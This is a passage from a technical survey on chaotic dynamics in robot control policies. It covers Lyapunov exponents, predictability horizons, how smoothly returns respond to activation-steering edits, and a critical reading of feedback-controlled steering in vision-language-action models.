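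The horizon depends only weakly on the initial gap. Halving the gap adds ln 2 / 0.161, or about 4 steps. Doubling the horizon to 114 steps would require an initial gap of 10⁻⁸, ten thousand times smaller. The tolerance matters little for the same reason. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 shortens the horizon by only 14 steps.

The gap stops growing once it is about as large as the region in which the system moves, called its *attractor*. Two values of y can never be more than 1 apart, so the gap never reaches a tolerance of 2, whatever horizon the formula gives. For a quantity with no natural limit, such as the distance a robot has walked, the gap can keep growing after the robot's posture has become unpredictable.

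Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues (1996), in *Predictability in the large*, call the formula a rough estimate, partly because the growth rate varies along a trajectory. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, illustrate this with the Lorenz system, a standard three-equation example of chaos. At one setting, the horizon averaged 10.8 time units with a standard deviation of about 1.8. At another, where quiet periods alternate with bursts of rapid growth, it averaged 8.2 with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so the average is a much less reliable guide to any single run.

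The growth rate can also change with the size of the gap. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* replaces the constant λ with a rate λ(δ) for gaps of size δ:

T = ∫ d(ln δ) / λ(δ), from g₀ to Δ

If gaps grow at 0.161 per step up to a size of 0.01 and at half that rate afterwards, the horizon is 29 + 57 = 86 steps instead of 57. Larger gaps usually grow more slowly, so the simple formula tends to give too short a horizon. In weather, for example, small-scale air currents become unpredictable very quickly, but Boffetta and colleagues note that large-scale forecasts work for about ten days.

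### Estimating the exponents

Simply running two copies of a system for a long time does not work, because the gap stops growing. With an exponent of 0.161, a gap of 10⁻⁴ reaches a size of 1 after about 57 steps. If it then stays there, the average growth rate over 1,000 steps comes out at only about 0.009. The standard method, which Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues published in 1980, avoids this by repeatedly resetting the gap. With Young and Pugeault's settings, it works as follows:

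1. Choose a starting state and make one displaced copy for each number in the state. Each copy is 10⁻⁴ away from the original, in a different perpendicular direction.
2. Run the original and all the copies for 10 steps under the same policy.
3. Subtract the original's state from each copy's state to get the new displacements.
4. Keep the first displacement as it is. Remove from the second any part that points along the first, remove from the third any part that points along the first two, and so on.
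5. For each displacement, divide the remaining length by 10⁻⁴ and record the logarithm.
6. Rescale every displacement to 10⁻⁴, place the copies at these new positions around the original's current state, and return to step 2.
7. After 100 rounds, add up the logarithms for each displacement and divide by the 1,000 steps.

If the first displacement grows fivefold in every round, for example, the largest exponent is ln 5 / 10 ≈ 0.161.

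Step 4 is necessary because every displacement gradually turns towards the fastest-growing direction. Without it, all the copies would end up measuring the largest exponent. For small displacements, steps 2 to 6 amount to a matrix calculation, which *Non-Normal Eigenvector Amplification in Multi-Dimensional Kesten Processes* (2025) writes as

AₜQₜ₋₁ = QₜRₜ

Here Aₜ describes how one round transforms small displacements, the columns of Q are the perpendicular directions, and the diagonal of R holds the growth factors. *Strong Fast Invertibility and Lyapunov Exponents for Linear Systems* (2021) warns that numerical errors from single rounds can persist in the averages, so a longer run is not necessarily more accurate.

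### Measurements on trained policies

Young and Pugeault trained policies with three widely used algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, on seven simulated control tasks, repeating each combination three times. They estimated the exponents from 20 starting states per policy. They describe this as the first study to measure the full set of exponents for trained neural policies in continuous control.

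With no actions at all, the largest exponent was zero in every task, so small differences neither grew nor shrank exponentially. The policies changed this:

- SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on the three simple tasks, which are moving a point to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up first.
- Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic even on these simple tasks.
- All three algorithms were chaotic on the four harder tasks, in which a two-legged robot stands, walks or runs and a cheetah-like robot runs.

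Chaos therefore came from the combination of policy and robot. The zero exponents don't prove that the robots' bodies can't amplify small differences by themselves, because a walker that takes no actions presumably collapses, and a robot lying still can amplify little. In one example with SAC, changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different rewards after about 50 steps.

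Young and Pugeault give exact values for Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment. They also trained a version that predicts three possible futures from the same state and penalises the policy when they spread apart. The horizons below come from the simple formula, with an initial gap of 10⁻⁴ and a tolerance of 1.

| Task | Exponent | Horizon in steps | Exponent with penalty | Horizon with penalty |
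|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point to target | 0.0326 | 283 | −0.0275 | none |
| Balance pole | 0.0249 | 370 | 0.0231 | 399 |
| Swing up pole | 0.0149 | 618 | 0.0235 | 392 |
| Walker stands | 0.1688 | 55 | 0.0654 | 141 |
| Walker walks | 0.1614 | 57 | 0.1405 | 66 |
| Walker runs | 0.1345 | 68 | 0.1106 | 83 |
| Cheetah runs | 0.0337 | 273 | 0.0283 | 325 |

The penalty made a large difference when the walker was standing but a small one when it was walking or running. The exponent for swinging up the pole actually rose.

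Chaotic policies can still perform well. Dreamer earned about 979 of a possible 1,000 points for balancing the pole, because the cart and pole stayed within a region of high reward even though they moved irregularly.

In an earlier study, *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh and Ravindran (2022) found a similar divide between simple and complicated machines. They calculated only the largest exponent, for trained policies in seven frictionless simulations. It was negative for a reaching arm (−0.005), a pendulum (−0.08) and a pole on a cart (−0.16). It was positive for the four systems with more joints than motors, from 0.32 for two poles on a cart to 0.81 for three.

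These figures are rates in continuous time, so their sizes can't be compared with the per-step values above. Ramesh and Ravindran stopped measuring once the agent reached its goal, typically after several hundred steps. A positive exponent over that period shows that small differences grew on the way to the goal, but the system may still be stable once the poles are upright.

### Rewards that leave part of the state free

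*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) attributes the chaotic dynamics of trained walkers to rewards that depend on only part of the state. For example, the reward for making a simulated humanoid walk depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso. The policy can earn full reward with its arms and legs in many different positions, so training does little to make it correct small differences there.

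If a policy ignores part of the state, a difference there may persist without growing, as the difference in position did for the walking robot that could not see where it was. For the difference to grow, something in the dynamics must also magnify it. Foot contacts are a likely candidate, since a slight change in posture can change when a foot lands and how hard it pushes.

GIFT is a second round of training intended to control the whole state:

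1. Train a policy on the original reward as usual.
2. Run it from 128 starting states for 1,000 steps each, and keep the run with the highest total reward as a reference.
3. Discard the original reward and continue training with a new one. At each step, find the point on the reference run closest to the current observation, and take the point after it as the target. The reward is 1 for landing exactly on the target and falls with distance, to 0.15 at a distance of 1.

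The new reward depends on every number the policy observes, so the policy is now also rewarded for correcting differences in the arms and legs. Young and Pugeault tested GIFT with SAC and another common algorithm, PPO. The table gives the largest exponents.

| Task | SAC | SAC with GIFT | PPO | PPO with GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker stands | 0.0433 | 0.0036 | 0.0084 | 0.0065 |
| Walker walks | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 0.0455 | 0.0526 |
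| Walker runs | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 0.1068 | 0.0635 |
| Humanoid stands | 0.0654 | 0.0057 | 0.0116 | 0.0036 |
| Humanoid walks | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 0.0117 | 0.0048 |
| Humanoid runs | 0.2058 | 0.0040 | 0.0096 | 0.0064 |

GIFT reduced SAC's exponents by a factor of 8 to 56 with little or no loss of reward. For the walking task, the horizon rises from about 139 steps to about 1,960, nearly twice the length of an episode. An initial gap of 10⁻⁴ would grow only to about 0.01 in 1,000 steps. The exponents are still positive, so small differences still grow, but much more slowly.

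Young and Pugeault describe the improvement as roughly tenfold for both algorithms, but in their own figures PPO's exponents fell by a factor of about three at most. On the walking task, PPO's exponent rose from 0.0455 to 0.0526, although the uncertainty is large enough that it may not have changed, and the average reward fell from 960 to 904.

PPO's low exponents on the humanoid tasks are not a success either, because a robot that has fallen over can be very predictable. Its policies had barely learned to control the humanoid even before GIFT, when they earned between 12 and 84 of a possible 1,000 points. Afterwards, they earned between 4 and 13.

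The SAC results fit the explanation about incomplete rewards, but GIFT also adds training and makes the policy follow one particular run, and either of these might reduce the exponent. Young and Pugeault add that the method may fail if the robot starts far from the reference run, if the reference passes through states that are hard to control, or if the observations leave out important parts of the state.

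### From an activation pulse to a displaced state

None of these measurements used steering edits. Young and Pugeault displaced the state of the simulated robot, and Ramesh and Ravindran calculated how such displacements would grow. Applying the results to a one-step activation pulse takes one extra calculation. The pulse changes the action from a to a′, and with f(s, a) as the next state, the initial gap is

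g₀ = the distance between f(s, a′) and f(s, a)

From then on, a policy without memory runs exactly as it would if someone had displaced the robot by hand. If a pulse changes a motor command by 0.01 and so moves the next state by 10⁻⁴, an exponent of 0.161 gives a horizon of about 57 steps. A pulse that moves the state ten times as far shortens the horizon by only 14 steps. In a chaotic loop, the strength of a pulse mainly affects when the edited and unedited runs separate.

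The pulse has no effect unless it changes the action, though. If a policy always takes its highest-scoring action from a short list, a weak pulse may leave the choice unchanged. The direction of the displacement also matters. If only a thousandth of the initial gap lies in the fastest-growing direction, the runs may take about 43 steps longer to separate.

Li and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of an activation pulse with the recurrent agents whose memories they also transplanted. They compared pairs of 1,000-step runs, slightly disturbing the combined state of memory and environment in one run of each pair. The trained agents had mostly negative exponents in mazes and in Jumper, an arcade-style game, whereas untrained networks had positive ones. Training therefore made these agents less sensitive to small disturbances, while the walking robots became chaotic.

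Li and colleagues took their measurements after the agents had settled into a repeated route, when stability is most likely. A maze also makes it easier for a disturbance to disappear, because the agent moves in whole squares and a small change in memory can fade before it changes a move. The published exponents leave out the two games in which disturbed memories took much longer to recover.

A negative exponent also does not protect against a large edit. Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, studied a similar maze agent that also settled into stable cycles with negative exponents. When they disturbed the parts of its memory most closely related to its route, its paths became twice as long and its success rate halved.

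To measure the exponents under a sustained edit, a researcher can run Benettin's procedure with the edit active in the original and every copy. Some sustained edits might make a loop less sensitive. In *Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering*, Lee (2026) edited robot-arm policies at every step, shrinking the activations most strongly in directions where they had varied little during expert demonstrations. With noisy observations, this raised average success rates by 3.7 to 12.0 percentage points on four simulated tasks. Success rates don't measure how fast small differences grow, so these results don't show whether the edit reduced the exponent.

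If the base loop is chaotic, the separation of two runs is weak evidence that a steering edit had a specific effect. With an exponent of 0.161, even a difference of 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of a computer's rounding error, grows to 1 in roughly 230 steps. A meaningless disturbance would therefore change the later trajectory as much as a carefully chosen pulse.

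## What remains predictable when trajectories are not

In the logistic map, yₜ₊₁ = 4yₜ(1 − yₜ), two runs that start 0.0001 apart are effectively unrelated after 13 steps. Yet almost every run spends a third of its time below 1/4, a third between 1/4 and 3/4, and a third above 3/4.

Both facts follow from substituting y = sin²θ, with θ between 0° and 90°. Since 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), each step doubles the angle and folds any result above 90° back, so 120° becomes 60°. The doubling drives nearby runs apart. But if many runs start with angles spread evenly from 0° to 90°, doubling spreads them evenly from 0° to 180°, and folding lays the upper half over the lower, so they again cover 0° to 90° evenly. The three regions of y correspond to angles below 30°, from 30° to 60°, and above 60°, so each holds a third of the runs at every step.

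### Invariant distributions

An *invariant distribution* is a distribution over states that one turn of the loop leaves unchanged. It is the stationary distribution from the section on contraction, except that the system can now be deterministic.

A chaotic system has many invariant distributions, but most of them don't describe typical runs. In the logistic map, a run that starts at exactly 3/4 stays there forever, so "always at 3/4" is an invariant distribution, but a run that starts slightly to one side soon leaves. *Linear response, or else* (Baladi, 2014) calls an invariant distribution *physical* if it gives the long-run share of time spent in each region for a set of starting states that a random start has some chance of hitting. The logistic map's physical distribution is the even spread of angles.

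The average of y over n steps approaches 0.5 at the usual statistical rate. Its typical error is 0.35/√n, or about 0.035 after 100 steps and 0.0035 after 10,000.

A pulse edit doesn't change the base loop, so it doesn't change the invariant distribution either. The pulse may change where every run is at step 500, but the share of runs in each region will be about the same unless the pulse has pushed some of them into another basin of attraction or an absorbing state. A sustained edit changes the loop and can shift the invariant distribution for as long as the edit lasts.

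Chaos rules out predicting a single long episode from per-step effects, but the average over many episodes may still be predictable. A researcher can always estimate the average return at one edit strength by running enough episodes. It is harder to know whether that estimate helps predict the average return at a slightly different strength.

### How return depends on the strength of an edit

Let J(α) be the discounted return when an edit has strength α. In a well-behaved system, |J(α) − J(0)| ≤ Cα for small α, so halving the edit halves the largest possible change. *Hölder smoothness* with an exponent p below one is a weaker property:

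|J(α) − J(0)| ≤ C αᵖ

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, prove a guarantee of this kind for deterministic policies in deterministic environments. They assume that the state stays within bounds, that the dynamics, the policy and the reward have limited steepness, and that gaps between runs grow no faster than a constant times e^(λt), where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. If λ is greater than −ln γ, where γ is the discount factor, the return is Hölder smooth with exponent

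p = −ln γ / λ

Their theorem concerns changes to a policy's weights. It also covers the sustained edit of adding αv at every step in an ordinary feedforward network, because this has the same effect as changing a layer's constant terms. A companion theorem about the starting state covers the displacement a pulse leaves.

The exponent p depends on how fast the gap between the two runs grows relative to how fast rewards are discounted. A gap of size δ takes about T = ln(1/δ) / λ steps to reach full size. After that, the runs may differ by a fixed amount of reward at every step, but discounting has reduced the weight of those steps to γᵀ, which equals δᵖ.

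With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.161, p is about 0.06. Halving the edit delays the separation by about four steps, and discounting over those steps lowers the bound by only about 4%. To halve the bound, the edit would have to be about 66,000 times weaker. The table applies the formula to exponents that Young and Pugeault measured for the walking task.

| Policy | Exponent λ | p at γ = 0.99 | Fall in the bound when the edit is halved | p at γ = 0.9 | Fall in the bound |
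|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer V3 | 0.161 | 0.06 | 4% | 0.65 | 36% |
| SAC | 0.066 | 0.15 | 10% | 1 | 50% |
| SAC with GIFT | 0.0047 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |

In the cells with p = 1, λ is below −ln γ, so discounting reduces the gap's contribution faster than the gap grows. The bound is then proportional to the size of the edit.

These figures are the guaranteed minimum smoothness of the return, which may be far smoother. Wang and colleagues note, for example, that a constant reward gives a perfectly smooth return however chaotic the dynamics are. The bound is tight when the two runs keep receiving different rewards for as long as their trajectories differ.

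One of their examples attains it. Each step multiplies the state s by a constant and cuts it off at ±1, and the cost per step is |s|. With a multiplier of 1.175 (whose logarithm is about 0.161) and γ = 0.99, the total discounted cost is 0 for a run that starts at exactly 0, about 60 out of a possible 100 for a start at 0.0001, and about 57 for a start at 0.00005. This system is unstable rather than chaotic, since every run ends up at a fixed state, so a rough return does not by itself show that a loop is chaotic.

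If the dynamics, policy and reward are smooth, the return over a finite number of steps is smooth too, but this helps little because its slope can be enormous. At λ = 0.161, a small gap can grow by a factor of about ten million in 100 steps.

### Measured roughness

Wang and colleagues also devised a way to estimate p. They add random noise of size σ to the policy's weights and measure the variance of the return, which should shrink roughly like σ²ᵖ as σ gets smaller. A smooth return gives a slope of about 2 on a log-log plot of variance against σ.

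At γ = 0.9, the slope for a pendulum was 1.98. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link arm, the estimate of p was 0.43. For a simulated one-legged hopper, the plot of return along a line through weight space was almost straight at γ = 0.8, uneven at 0.9 and jagged at 0.99.

These policies were randomly initialised, whereas steering starts from a trained one. Wang, Herbert and Gao later found, in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), that the return was jagged around an untrained hopper policy but smooth around the policy that had learned to stand. But Young and Pugeault's trained walkers remained chaotic, so training doesn't always remove the problem.

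### How random actions smooth the return

Many policies draw their actions at random around a preferred value. Suppose a policy draws a one-dimensional action from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its expected return in a given state is then a weighted average of Q over nearby actions:

L(μ, σ²) = ∫ Q(s, z) N(z; μ, σ²) dz

where N is the bell curve. The later paper by Wang and colleagues points out that L obeys the heat equation, with μ as position and σ² as time. Just as heat flow evens out a jagged temperature profile, random actions even out a jagged return. A ripple in Q with wavelength w shrinks by a factor of exp(−2π²σ²/w²). With σ = 0.1, a ripple of wavelength 1 keeps 82% of its height, while one of wavelength 0.1 all but vanishes.

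Together with the performance difference identity, this limits how much an edit can change the return. If an edit moves the mean action by at most e in every state, the total variation distance between the edited and unedited action probabilities is at most about 0.4e/σ. The effect on the expected return at each step is at most that distance times the range of Q, which is no more than 100 with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. The discounted weights of the steps also add up to 100, so the return changes by at most about 0.4 × 100 × 100 × e/σ = 4,000e/σ.

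For σ = 0.1 and e = 0.001, that bound is 40 points out of 100, which is hardly useful. But making the edit 100 times weaker lowers it to 0.4 points, whereas the Hölder bound at p = 0.06 would fall by only a quarter. The noise makes the bound proportional to the edit's size even if the loop is chaotic, although the constant of proportionality grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

A drawback of smoothing is that the smoothed return belongs to a different, noisier policy. Wang and colleagues used four noise levels to train the hopper to stand. Training went well at σ = 0.05 and 0.5 but not at 0.005, where the return was still too rough, or at 5, where the noise had smoothed away the solution. On a simulated two-propeller drone, training that started at the best policy moved away from it after one round because the spike in return there was so narrow.

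An edit's measured effect may therefore depend on whether the policy samples its actions or always takes the most probable one. Even if return changes smoothly with the edit's strength when the policy samples, it may not when the policy always takes the most probable action.

### Distributions of returns

The average return can also be far from the return of any individual episode. If half of the runs from a state earn +100 and half earn −100, the average is 0. In *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) study the whole distribution of returns and how much it changes with the starting state.

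Their first theorem concerns single runs. Suppose the closed loop stretches any gap by a factor of at most K_f per step, and the reward changes by at most K_R per unit of distance. Over T steps, the returns of two runs then differ by at most the initial gap times

K_R (1 + γK_f + … + (γK_f)ᵀ⁻¹)

With K_f = 1.175, K_R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is about 22 million after 100 steps.

The second theorem concerns distributions, and it assumes that:

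- rewards are bounded and change by at most K_R per unit of distance
- if two states are a distance g apart and the agent takes the same action in both, the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the next state is at most K_P g
- γK_P is less than one

Under these conditions, the theorem bounds the Wasserstein distance between the two return distributions by K_R g / (1 − γK_P), however long the episode. The bound requires γK_P < 1, so at γ = 0.99, K_P must be below about 1.01. If K_P and K_R are both 1, the multiplier on g is 100 instead of 22 million.

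Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a fully deterministic chaotic system can violate the second condition. They write that when the agent also observes the state perfectly, K_P equals K_f and the theorem offers no improvement. They argue that most practical problems contain enough noise to make K_P much smaller than K_f.

That argument needs more support than the paper gives it. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the distance between their means. If noise adds the same random amount to every next state, the means separate as fast as they would without it, and K_P doesn't fall. Noise lowers K_P only if it makes the average next state less sensitive to the current one. The paper's experiments measure training errors, gradients and returns, but not K_P.

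The second condition is also too weak, because it compares states under the same action and ignores how the policy reacts to the state. Suppose an agent in state s, between 0 and 1, can either stay put or jump to state 1. It receives reward s per step and jumps with probability s. All three conditions hold with K_P = K_R = 1, so at γ = 0.99 the return distributions from 0 and 0.001 should be at most 0.1 apart. But an agent at 0 never receives any reward, while an agent at 0.001 eventually jumps and has an average return of about 9, even if its first action is to stay. The proof treats the policy's next action as the same in both runs. Letting K_P describe the whole closed loop, including the policy's reactions, repairs the argument, at least for rewards that depend only on the state.

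Even in repaired form, the theorem is about changes in the starting state, not in the strength of an edit. So it would apply to the displacement left by a pulse, but not directly to a sustained edit.

### Linear response

Physicists and mathematicians have studied a question closely related to sustained edits, which is how a small, permanent change to a system's dynamics affects its long-run averages. Let ⟨φ⟩ be the long-run average of a quantity φ, such as walking speed, and let ε be the strength of the change. The system has a *linear response* if ⟨φ⟩ has a derivative with respect to ε, so that small changes shift the average in proportion. Climate scientists use this idea to estimate how average conditions respond to changes such as a rise in carbon dioxide.

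Ruelle (2009), in *A review of linear response theory for general differentiable dynamical systems*, derives a formula for the derivative. If F is the unedited loop and the change displaces each new state x by εX(x), then

d⟨φ⟩/dε = Σₙ ⟨X(x) · ∇φ(Fⁿ(x))⟩, summed over n = 0, 1, 2, …

where the gradient is with respect to x and the angle brackets average over the unedited system's invariant distribution. Each term is the average effect of a pulse n steps after it acted. A sustained edit is a series of pulses, and its effect on the average is the sum of theirs.

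The sum can be finite even in a chaotic system, where the effect of a pulse on a single run grows exponentially with n. One example is the doubling map, which doubles a number x between 0 and 1 and keeps the fractional part. Gottwald, Wormell and Wouters (2016), in *On spurious detection of linear response and misuse of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem*, take X(x) = sin 2πx and φ(x) = cos 2πx. Ten steps after a pulse, φ can differ by about 6,400ε in a single run. But the difference is positive for some starting points and negative for others, and its average over starting points is exactly zero, as it is for every n above zero. Only the immediate effect remains, which gives a derivative of −π, so a change of strength 0.01 shifts the average of φ by about −0.03.

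Ruelle proved in 1997 that linear response holds for smooth, *uniformly hyperbolic* systems. In these systems, every small displacement splits into a part that grows and a part that shrinks, each at or above a fixed exponential rate everywhere on the attractor.

### Systems whose averages do not respond smoothly

The logistic map is not uniformly hyperbolic, and its averages can change erratically when its rule changes slightly. If the 4 in the rule is replaced by a parameter a, a typical run at a = 3.80 wanders irregularly between 0.18 and 0.95, while at a = 3.83 it settles into repeating 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. Periodic windows, the ranges of a where typical runs settle into a cycle like this, exist arbitrarily close to every chaotic value of a, though most are extremely narrow.

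Even among the chaotic values of a, averages may not change smoothly with a. Baladi reports that, for certain values of a, a sequence of ever smaller changes ε shifts some average by amounts proportional to √ε. With this scaling, halving ε reduces the shift by only about 29%.

Gottwald and colleagues trace this to the flat top of the map's graph. One step takes runs from a fairly wide band around y = 1/2 to a very narrow band just below the maximum, so the invariant distribution has a spike there. Each later step carries the spike to a new place, which creates an endless series of smaller spikes. If α is the average stretching per step, the height of the nth spike falls like α^(−n/2), but the distance it moves per unit change in a grows like αⁿ. This movement grows so much faster than the spikes shrink that the average has no derivative with respect to a.

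A map that expands strongly everywhere can still respond more than proportionally to a small change if it has a corner. For some tent-shaped maps, Baladi shows that a change of size ε shifts the invariant distribution by order ε|ln ε|, which is only slightly worse than proportional. The invariant distribution can also fail to vary continuously with the map. Some sequences of chaotic logistic maps approach another chaotic logistic map while their invariant distributions approach a distribution other than that map's own.

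These failures may be hard to detect in practice. Gottwald and colleagues compared the average of y at 20 chaotic values of a near 3.8, spaced about one part in a million apart. With 100,000 steps at each value, a straight line fitted the averages acceptably. They needed more than 600,000 steps per value to detect the failure reliably, or about 30,000 when they replaced y with a quantity tuned to a single spike. Ruelle also expects noise to hide the smallest spikes in physical systems. A straight line may therefore describe the averages well enough in a steering experiment with a few hundred episodes, provided that the range of strengths contains no wide periodic window.

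A robot's state has many more variables than these maps, which might make its average behavior more predictable. Wormell and Gottwald (2019), in *Linear response for macroscopic observables in high-dimensional systems*, simulated large collections of logistic maps and tracked averages over the whole collection. When the parameter *a* varied smoothly from map to map, the overall average responded linearly for practical purposes, although no single map did. When *a* took only three different values and the maps did not interact, the overall average responded as irregularly as the individual maps.

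The opposite can happen in another of their examples, where each unit responds smoothly on its own. When each unit also reacts to the average of all the others, that average can become chaotic and lose its linear response. A robot's joints interact far more strongly than these units do, so we can't tell from either result how a steered walker would behave.

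## Edits adjusted by feedback during an episode

To put a mug in a microwave, a robot has to lower its hand, grip the mug, lift it, and slide it in below the top of the oven. An edit that pushes the hand upwards helps with the lift but works against the base policy whenever the hand has to come down or stay low. A fixed edit has the same strength at every stage, so there may be no strength that suits the whole task. A feedback edit adjusts its strength using measurements taken during the episode.

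The drone from the earlier one-number system, xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + uₜ, shows what this changes. Suppose a researcher wants it to fly 1 m to the side of its planned path. With a = 0.9, a fixed push of 0.1 m per step settles at 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 m. If the wind changes and a becomes 0.95, the same push takes the drone 2 m to the side. Now make the push proportional to the remaining error, u = K(r − x), where r is the target of 1 m:

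xₜ₊₁ = (a − K) xₜ + K r

With K = 0.4, the drone settles at 0.80 m when a = 0.9 and at 0.89 m when a = 0.95. Both heights are a little short of the target, but the wind now affects the result much less.

Feedback also changes the loop's multiplier from a to a − K. At a = 1.1, gaps between runs grow by 10% per step without feedback and shrink by 30% per step with K = 0.4. Too much feedback can make gaps grow that would otherwise shrink. With a = 0.9 and K = 2, the multiplier is −1.1, and the drone swings from side to side more and more widely.

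### How CTRL-STEER sets the strength

CTRL-STEER, the method of *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, applies feedback to OpenVLA, a robot policy with seven billion parameters. It builds on the fixed edits of Häon and colleagues, who overwrote selected neurons with a constant. Each neuron i in a feedforward layer adds mᵢvᵢ to the model's activations, where mᵢ depends on the input and training has fixed the vector vᵢ. CTRL-STEER chooses its neurons as follows:

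1. Convert each vᵢ into scores for the 32,000 tokens the model can output, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores. The weighted average of their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model) stands for the neuron's meaning.
2. For each of the words "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", find the five neurons closest in meaning.
3. Discard by hand any neuron whose tokens mix unrelated ideas, and keep the ten best.

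The edit replaces mᵢ with a strength α in these ten neurons. At each step the error is eₜ = c* − cₜ, where cₜ is the current height or speed of the robot's hand and c* is the target. The height target is twice the starting height and the speed target is 30 cm/s, both above anything the unedited robot reached.

A *PID controller*, a standard tool in engineering, turns the error into a strength:

αₜ = 4eₜ + 0.5(e₀ + e₁ + … + eₜ) + (eₜ − eₜ₋₁), kept between 0 and 20

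The first term responds to the current error. The sum grows while an error persists, which would remove the drone's remaining shortfall. The last term responds to how fast the error is changing and is meant to damp oscillation. All ten neurons get the same strength.

The alternative is a small controller trained separately for each task by reinforcement learning. It starts from the PID controller's behaviour and gives each neuron its own strength. Its inputs are the ten neurons' activations, their latest changes, the previous strengths and the fraction of the episode elapsed. Its reward at each step is the height or speed itself, plus a bonus of 100 to 1,000 points for completing the task. Raising the hand by 5 cm throughout a 900-step episode would add only 45 points, so the reward strongly favours completing the task.

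### What the fixed edits did

The main tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten household tasks each, and ran each task 20 times. At the strongest fixed setting, average success fell from 71.37% to 27.37% when the edit targeted height and to 1.8% when it targeted speed. The table averages the published results over the four suites.

| Edit | Success, height | Mean height | Success, speed | Mean speed |
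|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 79.2 cm | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed at 5 | 70.8% | 79.1 cm | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.3% | 79.0 cm | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Fixed at 20 | 27.4% | 75.6 cm | 1.8% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID controller | 71.0% | 79.1 cm | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 78.7 cm | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

The strongest edit was supposed to raise the hand, but the hand's mean height fell in all four suites, by 11 cm in the suite with the longest tasks and by 1 to 2 cm in the others. Mean speed rose in two suites and fell in two, although the fastest movements became faster in all four.

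Failed episodes probably explain much of this. In the paper's examples, strong edits made the robot hit the top of the microwave, drop objects and knock over things nearby. In another example, the robot often failed to grip the first object, so it never reached the part of the task where the hand is high. A successful run can stop early, while a failed one presumably continues to the limit of 900 steps. If an edit raises the hand to 1.10 m for 150 steps and the robot then gets stuck at 0.95 m for the other 750, the average is 0.975 m. That is lower than the roughly 1.06 m of an unedited run in two of the suites, even though the edit lifted the hand while the robot was still working.

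The same problem can make an edit look more effective than it was. The paper also adds up how far the hand is above a threshold over the whole episode, so a longer episode gives a higher total. On a second robot model, X-VLA, the strongest fixed edit raised this total from 162 to 627, but mean height fell from 1.041 to 1.020 m, the 95th percentile of height also fell, and success dropped from 59% to 25%. The total most likely rose because more episodes ran to the limit, which gave the hand more time above the threshold.

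The choice of neurons may also have contributed. The set includes neurons for both "up" and "down", and a fixed edit gives them all the same value. Even with neurons chosen for a single idea, Häon and colleagues found it hard to push a real arm beyond its usual range. Their "low" edit produced the lowest movements of any condition, but their "high" edit produced movements much like those with no edit. The "slow" and "fast" edits showed the same pattern, though in the speed tests the researchers executed only the unedited actions. They suggest that the model may already treat its normal movements as high and fast.

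### Whether feedback gave a better trade-off

Feedback clearly avoided the collapse at strength 20. The LIBERO results barely support the paper's larger claim that feedback gives a better trade-off between steering and success. With the PID controller, mean height was 0.1 cm below the unedited value, and mean speed was 14.26 cm/s, against 14.24 cm/s without an edit. An edit with almost no effect would also keep success high. Fixed edits of moderate strength had about the same success rates, at 71.3% for height at strength 10 and 71.6% for speed at strength 5.

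The averages could hide changes at particular stages, but the individual tasks the paper uses as examples also show little change. In the microwave task, success was 50% without an edit and also 50% when height was steered with the best fixed strength, the PID controller or the learned controller. Mean height was 1.06 m without an edit and 1.07 m with each of the three.

One reason may be that the PID controller hardly adjusted the strength. In the suites where the hand is usually about 1 m up, a target of twice the starting height leaves an error of about 1 m at every step. The first term of the formula then contributes about 4 and the sum adds 0.5 per step, so the strength reaches the cap of 20 after about 32 steps. If the sum covers only the last 20 steps, which is one way to read the paper's "control horizon", the strength levels off at about 14. Either way, the strength would be nearly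 constant for most of the episode. Engineers call this *windup*, a familiar problem when a controller stays far from its target for a long time.

Height error also doesn't measure what the task needs. When the hand moves down to grip an object, the error grows and the PID controller pushes upwards a little harder, which is the wrong response at that moment.

The learned controller succeeded more often, with success rates of 73.9% for height and 76.1% for speed. With 800 runs per condition, the gain for height is about as large as chance could produce, while the gain for speed is more convincing. But the controller's training rewarded task success directly, and the hand moved no faster on average than without an edit, so the gain looks like an improvement at the tasks themselves. When training started from random settings instead of the PID controller's behaviour, average success for speed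 was 71.0% in the paper's detailed results, about the same as with no edit.

It is also unclear how much the learned controller depends on feedback. Because it handles only one task and its input includes how much of the episode has passed, it could learn a fixed schedule, such as weakening the edit around the time the mug usually enters the microwave. Replaying its average edit strengths at fixed times would show whether reacting to the current run helps.

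The better evidence comes from pick-and-place tasks based on BridgeData V2, another robot dataset:

| Edit | Mean speed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 cm/s | 40.0% |
| Fixed at 20 | 25.2 cm/s | 14.9% |
| PID controller | 18.9 cm/s | 45.8% |
| Learned controller | 21.4 cm/s | 48.9% |

Here the learned controller raised speed by about a quarter, and success also rose. But the table includes no milder fixed edit, so a fixed strength of 5 or 10 might have had a similar effect.

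### Fixed edits aimed at success

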